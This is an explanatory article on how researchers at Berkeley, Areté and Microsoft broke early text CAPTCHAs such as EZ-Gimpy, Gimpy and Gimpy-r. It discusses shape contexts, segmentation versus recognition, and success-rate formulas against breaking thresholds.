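# How automated solvers broke text and image CAPTCHAs, and the part played by better character recognition

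## What a text CAPTCHA is and how breaking one is measured

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer sets and marks, and that most people can pass but current programs cannot. A text CAPTCHA shows a visitor an image of distorted letters or digits and asks them to type the characters. CAPTCHA stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge questions a person and a machine by teletype and tries to work out which is which. In a CAPTCHA, the judge is a computer. Microsoft's researchers preferred the name human interaction proof, or HIP.

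Websites wanted the test because programs, or bots, could abuse free services such as email on a large scale. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) describes bots that signed up for thousands of accounts every minute. It also describes a poll on the best graduate school in computer science, which the news site Slashdot ran in November 1999. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their own university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and every other school got fewer than 1,000.

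The search engine AltaVista was the first to use such a test, to stop people from automating the submission of web addresses to push their sites up the rankings. In 1997 Andrei Broder and his colleagues designed an image of random letters, each in its own typeface, rotated and scaled. According to Baird and Popat (2002), in *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*, Broder said the test cut spam submissions by over 95%. In September 2000 Udi Manber, chief scientist at Yahoo, brought a similar problem to Carnegie Mellon: bots were joining chat rooms and pointing people to advertising. Manuel Blum, Luis von Ahn and John Langford listed the requirements for a good test. A machine had to be able to generate and grade it, people had to be able to take it quickly, and it had to accept nearly all humans and almost no programs. It also had to resist attack for many years, even if attackers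 knew its algorithm. Yahoo soon adopted one of the group's designs, EZ-Gimpy, which showed a single English word obscured by distortion and clutter.

Baird and Popat's reason for using text rather than photographs was that a word has one correct reading, which maps onto one sequence of keystrokes. Pavlidis pointed out in *A Tutorial on CAPTCHA* that using pictures requires a person to first label a large database of them.

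### The hard-problem argument

The 2003 paper by von Ahn and colleagues gave CAPTCHAs a theory modeled on cryptography. Most modern ciphers have no outright proof that they are unbreakable. Cryptographers instead assume, for example, that no one can factor a 1,024-bit number in reasonable time, and then prove that breaking the cipher would violate that assumption. Von Ahn and colleagues replaced the factoring problem with an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence. Under their formal definition, at least a share α of people must pass the test with probability greater than β, and any program that passes with probability greater than η must be convertible into a solution to a problem that AI researchers agree is hard.

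If that holds, both outcomes are good. Either the test stands and websites can tell people from bots, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. A fast factoring method has no similar benefit, since its main use is breaking ciphers.

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" calls a problem hard if experts currently agree that it is, though many experts expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. The paper accepts this weakness because a CAPTCHA, unlike an encrypted file, does not have to stay secure for years. A program written next year cannot undo a registration that the test screened this year, and by then the designer can have switched to a new problem. The paper also requires that the test stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except its random choices. A test that relied on a secret book of paragraphs would not qualify, because someone who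 obtained the book could pass without advancing AI.

The argument does not settle whether a given scheme (one particular design of CAPTCHA) poses a hard problem. For text, the problem is to recover a word from an image distorted by a transformation drawn at random from some set. Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that the hardness depends mostly on the set of transformations, and they called slightly distorted text a somewhat easy case. So a program that beats a scheme has solved the reading problem for that scheme's distortions and perhaps for no others. The success rate alone doesn't show whether machine vision has advanced or the designer picked distortions that were easy to undo.

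### What OCR could read around 2000

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of text into machine-readable text, and by the late 1990s it did this very well on clean pages. In Route Fifty's 1999 review, *Top-notch accuracy makes OCR software package a must-have*, the program OmniPage Pro matched its maker's claim of 99% of characters correct on laser-printed documents in standard fonts. It still read odd fonts with more than 88% accuracy, except on the worst third-generation photocopies. In a 2004 Microsoft paper, *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard wrote that recognizing high-resolution print had been virtually solved ten years earlier, but that cursive handwriting recognition was still too inaccurate for most people to rely on.

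OCR accuracy fell quickly as image quality got worse. In *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy*, Rice, Jenkins and Nartker (1995) ran eight systems on more than 1,500 pages of letters, reports, magazines and newspapers. Roughly half or more of the errors came from the worst fifth of the pages in each sample. Only two systems got above 90% of characters right on letters sent by standard-quality fax. Touching or broken characters were a very common cause of error in every sample.

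CAPTCHA designers could exploit the image defects that OCR software handled badly. Baird, with two colleagues at Berkeley, built PessimalPrint, which thickened letters until they merged, thinned them until they fragmented, and added noise. They found settings at which ten graduate students could always read the image and three commercial OCR products never could. *Using Character Recognition and Segmentation to Tell Computer from Humans*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, called this kind of work a role reversal because it used decades of knowledge about reading text to stop machines from reading it.

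Baird and Popat concluded that the gap between human and machine vision was wide and closing slowly. The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to, because it tested general-purpose products, whereas an attacker can write a program tailored to a single scheme. PessimalPrint also drew its words from a list of 70, so anyone with the list could guess without looking at the image and be right about 1.4% of the time.

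### From image to answer

*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) divides reading a CAPTCHA into two problems. Segmentation is finding where each character lies, in the right order, and recognition is deciding which character each piece shows. A two-stage solver segments the image first and then recognizes the characters. Microsoft's work found that segmentation was harder for a program.

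A solver usually simplifies the image before cutting it up. Thresholding turns every pixel darker than a cut-off black and every lighter one white. On the usual scale, where 0 is black and 255 is white, Rice and colleagues set the cut-off at 127 for letters and magazines but at 75 for English newspapers, whose paper is darker. Thresholding discards information, and two of their systems made 10 to 40% fewer errors on most samples when they read the original grey images instead. It also works badly when text and background have similar brightness, which is partly why designers of early schemes used busy backgrounds.

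Edge detection marks the places where brightness changes sharply. The result shows only outlines, which give a program the shape of a letter even if the letter's shade varies from one challenge to the next.

Once the image is black and white, a program can look for connected components, which are groups of text-coloured pixels linked by unbroken paths of touching pixels. In a word with clear gaps, each letter is usually one component, so finding the components separates most of the letters (a lower-case "i" makes two because of its dot). Letters that touch merge into one component, and a letter with a line scratched through it may split in two. Touching and broken letters also caused problems for the OCR systems of 1995.

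The last step, a dictionary check, is optional. It compares the solver's reading with a list of possible words and rejects or corrects a reading that does not match. For example, it can fill in the missing letter in T_BLE to give TABLE. The check helps only when the scheme uses real words or strings that resemble words.

### The arithmetic of a break

A solver gets credit for a challenge, meaning one image from the scheme, only if every character is right. Let s be the share of challenges that it segments correctly, r the share of correctly segmented characters that it recognises, and n the number of characters. Then

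success rate = s × rⁿ

Chellapilla and Simard reported the success rate of their attacks as the segmentation rate multiplied by the character recognition rate raised to the power of the number of characters. For example, a hypothetical solver that segments 90% of eight-character challenges correctly and recognizes half the characters would solve 0.9 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.35%, of challenges. If it recognized 95% of the characters, it would solve about 60%.

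| Characters named correctly (r) | Challenges solved (s = 0.9, n = 8) |
|---|---|
| 32% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.35% |
| 57% | 1% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 83% |

Because the recognition rate r is multiplied in eight times and the segmentation rate s only once, a modest gain in r greatly increases the success rate, though never above s. With perfect recognition and a segmentation rate of 10%, the solver succeeds 10% of the time.

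The formula makes the doubtful assumption that errors are independent, so that misreading the third character doesn't change the chance of misreading the fourth. Rice and colleagues raised the same concern about repeated words on a page, since the defect that spoils one occurrence may be present in all of them. In a CAPTCHA, the distortion often covers the whole image, making every character easy to read in some challenges and nearly impossible in others. Suppose the invented solver reads 90% of characters in half the challenges and 10% in the other half. Its average is still 50%, but it now solves about 19% of challenges, not 0.35%. When errors cluster like this, the formula underestimates the solver's success rate, which is a reason to prefer a direct count of whole challenges solved wherever researchers supply one.

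### How much success counts as a break

A person who fails a CAPTCHA three times may give up on the website, but a program can keep trying. At one answer a second, it makes 86,400 attempts a day, and a 1% success rate gives it 864 new accounts. For this reason, Chellapilla and Simard wanted people to solve a challenge more than 80% of the time and a script with reasonable resources to succeed less than 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 tries. At a 0.01% success rate, the same program would get about nine accounts a day.

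The figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from comparing the cost of automatic attempts with the cost of paying a person to solve challenges. If an automatic attempt costs a ten-thousandth of what the person charges per solution, a program with a 0.01% success rate breaks even, and below that rate the person is cheaper. In *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) similarly describe the designer's aim as making the computing or development needed for a break unprofitable without driving people away. On this reasoning, the threshold should fall as computing gets cheaper and rise when attempts are scarce.

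Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, thought a 0.01% threshold too ambitious, since even random guesses can succeed, and proposed 1% instead. The Stanford group also changed what the percentage measures. Websites usually limit the number of attempts from one internet address, so a sensible attacker skips challenges that look difficult. The group therefore separated coverage, the share of challenges the solver attempts, from precision, the share of its answers that are correct, and applied the 1% threshold to precision. A solver that sees 1,000 challenges, answers 200 and gets 50 right has a coverage of 20% and a precision of 25%, though it has solved only 5% of the challenges it saw.

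Because the two standards differ a hundredfold, they disagree on whether some schemes are broken. The hypothetical solver that reads half its characters succeeds 0.35% of the time, which breaks the scheme by Microsoft's standard but not by Stanford's. The same is true of blind guessing on EZ-Gimpy, which succeeds about 0.17% of the time because the dictionary held only about 600 words. PessimalPrint used only 70 words, so blind guessing breaks it by both standards.

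Microsoft's goal also covers people, which is useful because a test that nobody can read would satisfy the 1% threshold. The need for people to pass limits how far a site can reduce a program's success rate by asking for several solutions in a row. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that a program with a 10% success rate drops to 1% if it has to pass twice. Getting it to 0.01% takes four passes in a row, which a person who solves 90% of challenges would manage only 66% of the time. Allowing an occasional mistake helps, but it requires more challenges per visitor.

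A 1% success rate is much easier to test for than 0.01%. Bursztein and colleagues asked for at least 1,000 challenges that the solver had not seen in training, so a solver needs at least ten correct answers to reach 1%, and one lucky answer is not enough. A solver with a true rate of 0.01% would most likely get none of those 1,000 right. To be 95% confident that a solver's true rate is below 0.01%, a researcher would need to see it fail about 30,000 challenges in a row.

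## Reading dictionary words through clutter, 2002 to 2004

The Carnegie Mellon group put the code for two of its tests, Gimpy and EZ-Gimpy, online and challenged AI researchers to write programs that could pass them. Gimpy, the harder of the two, overlays distorted words in pairs, adds clutter, and asks the visitor to type any three of them. Carnegie Mellon's descriptions mention seven words, but the images that researchers at Berkeley attacked contained ten, some of them repeats. EZ-Gimpy shows one word, always in black letters and the same font, on a background that may be speckled noise, a grid or a pattern such as swirls.

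Yahoo chose the easy version, EZ-Gimpy, because Udi Manber feared that the full Gimpy would drive away a significant number of real customers, according to Robinson (2002), in *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* Before anyone had broken either test, Carnegie Mellon asked several AI specialists to look at them, including Jitendra Malik, who worked on computer vision at Berkeley. He predicted that he could beat EZ-Gimpy fairly easily, but said he didn't yet know how to solve Gimpy. He also doubted that the work would be worthwhile, because a small change to the puzzle would defeat a program written for it.

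By September 2002 Malik and his doctoral student Greg Mori had beaten EZ-Gimpy with a program they wrote in five days, according to the Berkeley news release in ScienceBlog's *Researchers Crack Web Bot Security System*. Henry Baird and Monica Chew had already modified an OCR program to pass Yahoo's test about 20% of the time. But Robinson (2002) explained in *Up to the Challenge* that their program always solved the same images, so Yahoo could stop showing them. The Berkeley program examined randomly chosen points and could solve different images on each run, so Yahoo had no fixed set to remove.

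### Shape contexts

*Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), by Mori and Malik, relied on a way of describing shapes that Malik had developed with another student, Serge Belongie. A program first detects edges and picks a set of points along them. From any one point, it could then record the exact direction and distance to every other point. That would describe the shape completely, but a slightly bent copy of the same letter would no longer match.

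The shape context is a coarser record. Imagine a dartboard centered on the point, with rings and sectors that divide the surrounding area into bins. The program counts how many of the other edge points fall into each bin:

h(k) = the number of other edge points that lie in bin k

The rings get wider towards the outside, so the record locates nearby points more precisely than distant ones. A bend in the letter moves distant points further than near ones, but the outer bins are wide enough that the distant points often stay in the same bin. A matching program built on this idea had already reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

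Those digits had clean backgrounds, but in a CAPTCHA, edges from the clutter fall into the same bins as edges from the letters. Mori and Malik therefore also recorded the direction of the edges. Each bin holds the sum of small arrows that point along the edges inside it, so a bin crossed by a long stroke differs from a bin full of random speckle, even if both contain the same number of points.

The original matching method was also too slow to run against hundreds of candidates. The Berkeley programs first make a quick comparison at a few points, which rules out most candidates, and then run the slow comparison only on the rest.

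### From letters to words

Mori and Malik's first method, Algorithm A, starts with single letters. They stored about 100 descriptors from a clean image of each of the 26 letters. Given a challenge, the program computes descriptors at only 30 to 50 points. A busy background produces edges almost everywhere, so the program favors points where the texture changes, which tend to lie on or near a letter. It compares each descriptor with the stored ones, and a close match counts as a vote for a letter at a particular place. The voting leaves at most about 100 guesses about which letter is where, and a cut-off on the scores reduces them to between 5 and 30.

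Many of these guesses are wrong. Mori's web page *High Level Description* uses an image of the word "profit" as an example, in which the "p" also matches an "o" and the border between the "p" and the "r" looks a bit like a "u".

The program next links the guesses into a graph. It draws an arrow from one letter to another if the second lies to the right of the first and the two neither overlap too much nor stand too far apart. Every route along the arrows spells a string, but nearly all of the strings are nonsense, such as "pfql". Instead of following every route, the program lists all the three-letter sequences in the graph, usually about 1,000, and checks them against the 561 words in EZ-Gimpy's dictionary. It keeps a word only if all of the word's three-letter sequences are on the list. For "profit", these are "pro", "rof", "ofi" and "fit". The program then confirms that each remaining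 word forms an unbroken route, because its sequences might come from different parts of the image.

This works so well because a wrong word is unlikely to have all its three-letter sequences on the list. There are 26³ = 17,576 possible sequences, so a list of 1,000 covers about 6% of them. If the list were random, all four sequences in a six-letter word would be on it by chance roughly once in 95,000 times. Real lists are not random, because neighboring sequences share letters, and the pruning typically leaves between one and ten words. The program then does the slow comparison on only those words, warping each stored letter to fit the image and measuring how much warping the fit needed. In the worked example, the pruning left "roll" and "profit", and the program chose "profit" because its score of 9.42 was lower than the 11.94 for "roll".

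Mori and Malik generated 200 EZ-Gimpy images, used nine for tuning and tested on the other 191. Algorithm A solved 158 of them, or 83%. Under the pruning rule, missing one letter removes every sequence that contains it, including the right word. Mori and Malik mentioned a softer, probabilistic search as an alternative.

Algorithm A locates and identifies letters in a single step, without cutting the word into characters. It then rules out false letters mainly by using the dictionary.

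### Whole words at once

Recognizing individual letters first fails on Gimpy because, where two words overlap, even people can hardly read a letter-sized piece of the image. They can read the word when they see all of it, so Algorithm B matches whole words. Its descriptor covers a wide, flat ellipse that reaches about four letters to either side.

Comparing this descriptor with every word in the dictionary would take too long, so the program first looks for the opening or closing pair of letters, which often stick out of the clutter. The 411 words in Gimpy's dictionary begin with 128 pairs and end with 112, so knowing one pair narrows the choice to three or four words on average. The program can seldom identify the pair with certainty, so it keeps about 20 candidate words and cuts these to about four with a quick whole-word comparison.

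For each of the four candidate words, the program erases the edges that would belong to that word and looks for a second word in what remains. This gives 16 possible pairs. The program draws the two words of each pair on top of each other and compares the drawing with the challenge. It scores a word only on the edges that fit best, because clutter usually ruins the middle of a word. The three highest-scoring words in the whole image become the answer.

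Mori and Malik tried this on 24 Gimpy images. The program got at least one word right in 92% of them, at least two in 75%, and all three in 33%, or eight images. On their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, they explained the drop by noting that a program that gets each word right 70% of the time will get all three right only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

Errors seem to have been nearly independent here. The results imply 48 correct words out of 72, or 67%. If errors at that rate were independent, the program would get at least one word right in 96% of images, at least two in 74%, and all three in 30%. One possible reason is that each pair of words in Gimpy has its own tangle, so the difficulty of one pair has little bearing on the others.

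The test used only 24 images, and eight successes are compatible with a true rate between about 18% and 53%. The 33% figure is therefore imprecise, but even 18% is far above both the 0.01% and 1% standards, so Gimpy was clearly broken.

Algorithm B also did better than Algorithm A on EZ-Gimpy, solving 176 of the same 191 images (92%). Nine of the 15 errors occurred because the right word was missing from the shortlist of ten, and the other six because the slow comparison chose the wrong word from it (Mori, Belongie and Malik, 2005, *Efficient Shape Matching Using Shape Contexts*).

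The 2005 paper also contains a nearly controlled test of how much the improvement in machine vision mattered. The same program solved only 53% of the images when it used the older shape context, which counts edge points and ignores their direction. The dictionary was the same both times, so the better descriptor accounts for the whole gain of 39 percentage points.

### What the dictionary gave away

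Blind guessing alone breaks EZ-Gimpy by Microsoft's standard. The list has 561 words, so a guess succeeds about 0.18% of the time, as Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues noted in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005). The Southeast Missourian's *Researchers battling Web bots* quotes Ari Juels of RSA Security, a computer security company, who had designed a program that could beat AltaVista's test of random characters once in every 500 tries, only slightly more often than blind guessing succeeds on EZ-Gimpy.

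Random guessing rarely works on Gimpy. If the image contains ten different words, someone who types three different ones at random from a list of 411 is right about once in 96,000 tries. The odds are worse if the image repeats words. But Yahoo thought the puzzle was too hard for its customers.

The dictionary also makes reading much easier. EZ-Gimpy's list has fewer than 676 words, the number of possible two-letter strings, so a solver identifying one of its words, typically about five letters long, chooses among fewer options than one reading two random letters. A program can misread or miss much of the word and still find the only entry that fits.

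Both Berkeley methods could answer only with words from the dictionary, and Mori and Malik reported no test without it, so the success rates don't show how well the programs could read the letters alone. Microsoft's researchers later solved about a third of EZ-Gimpy images with a neural network and no dictionary, which suggests that the dictionary helped a great deal but that the letters were also fairly easy to read.

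Luis von Ahn, who designed Gimpy with Blum, suggested longer words or several tests in a row as a remedy. Longer words might not have helped if they still came from a public list. A long word has more three-letter sequences, so fewer wrong words survive pruning by chance, but the program also has more letters to miss.

### Undoing the distortion

In 2004 Moy, Jones and two colleagues at Areté Associates, a California company, tried to measure the distortion and compensate for it, instead of using a description that tolerates distortion. They presented this work in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*.

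For EZ-Gimpy, Moy and colleagues again used the list of 561 words. They stored a clean picture of each word and marked its three most distinctive spots, which they called cores. The program strips out the background and looks for the cores in the challenge. Working outwards from a core, it then lays the rest of the stored word over the challenge in 24 small overlapping patches, and rotates, stretches or shrinks each patch until it fits best. It chooses the word whose patches fit best overall. They developed the program on 1,000 images and tested it on another 1,000, of which it identified 99% correctly. Each image took about 18 seconds.

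Thayananthan, Stenger and colleagues (2003), in *Shape Context and Chamfer Matching in Cluttered Scenes*, compared shape contexts with an older technique that slides a template's outline over the image and measures how far it lies from the nearest edges. They found that clutter strongly affected shape contexts. According to Moy and colleagues, the Thayananthan group's attack on EZ-Gimpy succeeded 93% of the time. Three groups using different matching techniques had therefore each solved more than nine in ten EZ-Gimpy images. All three attacks used the word list, which probably mattered more than the choice of technique.

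Gimpy-r is a better test of reading because it has no dictionary. It shows four random letters, drawn from a set of 19 and printed in two fonts, over colored patterns such as boxes and ripples. There are 19⁴ = 130,321 possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds less than 0.001% of the time. Comparing a challenge with every possible answer would take too long, so Moy and colleagues used a two-stage solver.

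After removing the background, the program cuts between neighboring letters along a path that stays equally far from both. It then stretches each curved slice into a rectangle, which removes most of the distortion. Next it sorts the letters by whether they contain a closed loop, as "a" and "p" do, because bending a letter can't create or remove a loop. Within each group, it chooses the stored letter whose outline has to move least to match the outline in the image.

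This alone solved 52% of the 564 images that the group used to develop the program. The group then tabulated which letters the program confused and added rules to separate them. To tell "h" from "n", for example, the program compares the height of the arch with the height of the letter. With these rules it solved 85%.

The formula s × rⁿ can be checked against their counts. The program found four separate letters in 553 of the 564 images, so s is 98% and n is 4.

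| Version of the program | Letters recognized (r) | Formula's prediction | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline matching only | 85.1% | 51% | 52% |
| With rules for confusable letters | 96.3% | 84% | 85% |

The prediction is almost exact both times. Segmentation was the same in both versions, so better character recognition clearly broke the scheme more thoroughly. It could do so only because the program could already separate the letters nearly every time.

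The 85% overestimates how well the program would do on new images, because the group had tuned its rules on those same images. Von Ahn supplied 736 others as a blind test, and the program solved 576, or 78%. Moy and colleagues blamed over-tuning for the drop.

### Object recognition and Yahoo's reply

The researchers saw these attacks as progress in general object recognition. On their project page, Mori and Malik compared finding letters and joining them into "TAME" to finding hands, feet, elbows and faces and joining them into a person. Malik told Robinson that makers of OCR software had dealt with the human ability to recognize objects only in a limited way because their programs had to run far faster than a person reads. Without that constraint, he said, text recognition could become much more powerful. Moy and colleagues also applied their patch method to matching fingerprints and reported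 great success.

Blum, one of the test's designers, was impressed that Mori and Malik had used a very general technique. In *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*, von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004) called the Berkeley program significant progress in text recognition, the benefit that, by their hard-problem argument, would follow when a program broke a test.

This probably claims too much for EZ-Gimpy. Shape contexts existed before the attack and already worked well on handwritten digits, and adapting them took five days. The improved descriptor was an advance, as the jump from 53% to 92% shows, but the problem it solved was much narrower than reading distorted text. Mori and Malik noted that the words were flat objects with no changes in viewing angle, shading or lighting. EZ-Gimpy may not even have met the Carnegie Mellon group's definition of a hard problem, since Malik, one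 of the experts the group had consulted, had said in advance that it would be fairly easy to beat. Gimpy fits the definition better, since Malik did not then know how to solve it.

Manber told Robinson that the break was nice from an academic's point of view, but "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done." Yahoo was slow to do that work, and its email sign-up page still used EZ-Gimpy in January 2004, according to *CAPTCHAs (also known as Reverse Turing Tests) and Password Security* (Peck, 2004). Yahoo may have been slow because the test was not its main problem. Even before the break, Manber had told Robinson that account abuse was still increasing and that some companies seemed to be using people to open accounts for hours a day, which no CAPTCHA would stop.

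Yahoo introduced a new scheme in August 2004, almost two years after the Berkeley attack. According to Chellapilla and Simard, it used random strings of letters and digits, averaging five characters, in several fonts. The images were black and white, and connected lines and arcs replaced the textures and grids as clutter. If Yahoo used all 26 letters and ten digits, a five-character string had about 60 million possible values, too many for blind guessing. Because the strings were random, the Berkeley methods had no word list to search, and an attacker had to find the characters among the lines and read every one correctly.

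## Separating segmentation from recognition, 2004 to 2005

Kumar Chellapilla and Patrice Simard at Microsoft studied whether locating the characters in a CAPTCHA or reading them was harder for a program. They worked in machine learning, in which programs improve by practicing on examples, and they wanted to find tasks that people still did better than programs. CAPTCHAs seemed a good place to look because their designers had tried to create such tasks.

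### One recognizer for six schemes

Chellapilla and Simard attacked the CAPTCHAs of the email services Mailblocks and Gmail, the domain registrar Register.com and the ticket seller Ticketmaster, as well as EZ-Gimpy and the scheme that replaced it at Yahoo. For each experiment they labeled 2,500 challenges by hand. They used 2,000 for the recognizer (1,600 for training, 200 for tuning and 200 for testing) and the other 500 to test segmentation. They used no dictionary, because only some of the schemes had one and they wanted to compare the designs on equal terms.

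The recognizer was a convolutional neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. Its first two layers slide small grids of weights across the image, and each grid responds to one pattern, such as an edge or a corner, wherever it occurs. After each of these layers the program halves the resolution, so a letter a pixel or two off center gives almost the same result. Two more layers combine the responses into a score for every possible character. During training, the program compares its answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

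This network misread 0.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, against 0.6% for the shape-context method. It also needed no rules for telling "h" from "n", which Moy and colleagues had written by hand for Gimpy-r. Chellapilla and Simard kept the same design for a new scheme and trained it on new examples.

The segmentation routines were written by hand, with a separate one for most schemes. They turn the image black and white and look for connected components about the size of a character. The Mailblocks routine also splits components that are too big to be one letter. EZ-Gimpy needed three versions, one for backgrounds without a grid, one for black grids and one for white grids. Ticketmaster drew crisscrossing lines over its text, so its routine removes thin objects and keeps thick strokes. Google warped its letters, set them along a curve and placed them so close together that they often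 touched, but it used no lines or textures.

| Scheme | Average length (n) | Challenges segmented (s) | Characters recognized (r) | All characters recognized (rⁿ) | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 7 | 88.8% | 95.9% | 74.6% | 66.2% |
| Register | 5 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 50.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo (EZ-Gimpy) | 4.8 | 56.2% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 6.23 | 16.6% | 82.3% | 29.7% | 4.9% |
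| Yahoo version 2 | 5 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 78.2% | 45.7% |
| Google | 6.5 | 10.2% | 89.3% | 47.9% | 4.89% |

All six schemes count as broken by both standards. Even the lowest success rate, 4.89% for Google's scheme, is nearly 500 times Microsoft's limit of 0.01%. These rates come from the success formula rather than a count of solved challenges, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

### Where the errors came from

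Chellapilla and Simard concluded that most of the errors came from segmentation, although they had spent most of their development time on it. Readers can check this by comparing s in the table with rⁿ, the chance of reading every character once the program has found them all. The step with the lower value caused more of the failures.

The claim that segmentation is the harder step holds for both Yahoo schemes, Ticketmaster and Google. On Google's scheme, the program failed to segment nine challenges in ten. But recognition caused more failures on Mailblocks and Register. The program failed to segment 11% of Mailblocks challenges, and it would misread at least one character in 25% of those it did segment. On Register, perfect segmentation would have raised the success rate only from 47.8% to 50.1%, whereas perfect recognition would have raised it to 95.4%. With 500 test challenges for segmentation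 and 200 for recognition, these gaps are too wide to be due to chance.

The paper first makes the claim about Mailblocks, where it is wrong. Chellapilla and Simard were probably comparing the 11.2% of challenges that the program segmented wrongly with the 4.1% of characters that it misread, but these are percentages of different things.

The data better support a narrower claim, that segmentation is what separates strong schemes from weak ones. The segmentation rate varies more than ninefold across the six schemes, but rⁿ varies less than threefold. Ranking the schemes by segmentation rate gives the same order as ranking them by total success, except that Mailblocks and Register swap places.

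A low segmentation rate can also result from a crude segmentation routine. Chellapilla and Simard wrote that a better routine could significantly improve on the 10.2% rate for Google's CAPTCHA. For Ticketmaster's, they built a single method for simplicity, though they thought a combination of methods had potential. The 4.9% totals are therefore minimum estimates of how breakable the two schemes were.

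The Microsoft solver solved 45.7% of CAPTCHAs in Yahoo's new scheme, compared with 34.4% in its earlier one, EZ-Gimpy. Segmentation was about as easy as before, and recognition was easier. Dropping the dictionary hurt attackers who relied on the word list, but it did not protect against a solver that read the characters one at a time.

### Why finding the characters is hard

Chellapilla and Simard gave three reasons why segmentation is difficult. One is the amount of computing it takes. A recognizer judges one piece of the image at a time, so a program that doesn't know where the letters are has to run it at many positions.

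Most of those positions hold something other than a letter, such as half of one, the gap between two, or a letter's tail joined to a stray line. The recognizer has to reject all of these, which is harder than telling a few dozen characters apart because non-characters are too varied to sample properly for training. As a result, many learning programs detect characters that are not there.

The remaining reason is combinatorial. Suppose the program has narrowed the image down to 20 candidates, of which eight are real characters and 12 are false. The number of ways to choose eight from 20 is

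20! / (8! × 12!) = 125,970

and only one of them is right. A program that chose at random would succeed about once in 126,000 tries, well below the 1 in 10,000 that Microsoft was willing to allow.

Chellapilla and Simard found between one and four false candidates for each real character in images they had designed to be hard to segment. For eight characters, they put the number of possible choices between 12,870 (eight from 16) and 10,518,300 (eight from 32). The upper figure looks like a slip, because 32 candidates means three false ones for each real one. Four false ones for each would give 40 candidates and about 77 million choices.

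A sensible solver would narrow the choices instead of guessing at random. Characters run from left to right and overlap little, which rules out many of the choices, and the recognizer's confidence in each candidate can rank the rest. Chellapilla and Simard outlined a solver that would run the recognizer everywhere, keep the confident guesses, multiply the eight probabilities for each possible string and answer with the most probable one, but they had no results for it. The counts therefore measure how badly random guessing would do, and a guided search might do far better.

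### People and machines on single characters

Even if segmentation is the harder job, distorting the letters more might make recognition hard too. In 2005 Chellapilla, Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft tested this. Their earlier comparison of people and machines had been uneven, because people read whole eight-character images while the network received single characters. Chellapilla and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison invalid at high levels of distortion and clutter, where people also had to segment the characters.

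In the new study, Chellapilla and colleagues tested people and a neural network on single characters. They used capital letters and digits in Times New Roman, leaving out I, O, Q, 0 and 1 because people confuse them. Each of the seven experiments varied one kind of distortion from mild to severe and used 110,000 computer-generated characters: 90,000 to train the network, 10,000 to tune it and 10,000 to test it. The human participants were 44 employees of a large software company. They saw ten characters at a time, each in its own box, and typed their answers at their own pace, averaging 19 seconds per ten.

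Two of the experiments bent the characters. Global warp stretches and bends a whole letter, which is meant to defeat programs that match it against a stored template. Local warp adds ripples about as wide as the letter's strokes, to defeat programs that look for features such as stroke thickness or serifs. The other five experiments added arcs. Foreground arcs are the color of the text and tend to join neighboring characters, while background arcs are the color of the background and cut characters into pieces. The arcs were either 2 or 4 to 5 pixels wide, to match the thin and thick strokes of Times letters.

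The network's error rates in the table come from the team's companion paper on segmentation-based designs, which tested the two warps without extra rotation or scaling. The last column describes the people in the single-character study.

| Distortion | Network's errors, mildest to most severe setting | How people did |
|---|---|---|
| Local warp | 0.01% to 3.5% | Accurate at the two milder settings, poor at the two severe ones |
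| Global warp | 0.04% to 4.8% | Slightly worse than the network, but above 85% throughout |
| Thin foreground arcs | 0.04% to 3.1% | Accurate at first, then a rapid fall at the two highest densities |
| Thick foreground arcs | 0.27% to 34% | Rapid fall, and well below the network |
| Thick foreground arcs that don't cross the character | 0.16% to 0.30% | Close to 100% throughout |
| Thin background arcs | 0% to 0.06% | Close to 100% throughout |
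| Thick background arcs | 0.01% to 1.2% | Accurate at first, then a mild fall |

In every experiment the network did as well as people or better. The paper's title, *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, is true mainly for the severe settings, which no website could use because its customers would fail. At the mild settings, people and the network were both close to 100% accurate. The comparison also favored the network, which was trained on 90,000 characters in a single font, while the participants were office workers who looked at ten characters at a time.

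Neither point helps the designer much, because an attacker can train a network on one scheme as the researchers did. To use recognition as a defense, a designer needs a distortion that people handle better than the machine does, and none of the seven distortions met that requirement.

The success formula shows that recognition was far from providing enough protection. To keep a solver's success rate on eight-character challenges down to 0.01%, a designer would have to distort the characters until the network recognized only about 32% of them, while people would need to read nearly 99% of characters correctly to pass 90% of challenges. The network did worst on the densest thick arcs, where it still recognized 66% of characters. With perfect segmentation, it would solve about 3.6% of those challenges, 360 times the target rate, even though the arcs had wiped out so much of the letters that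 people could hardly read them.

The team's studies with whole images supported the same conclusion. In the paper on human-friendly designs, Chellapilla and colleagues reported that varying particular distortions made tests hard for people but too easy for programs. For example, people's accuracy dropped sharply once global warp went past 270 on the team's scale, while the network misread only 8% of characters at 360. The network made no errors in the test set when letters were rotated by up to 45 degrees.

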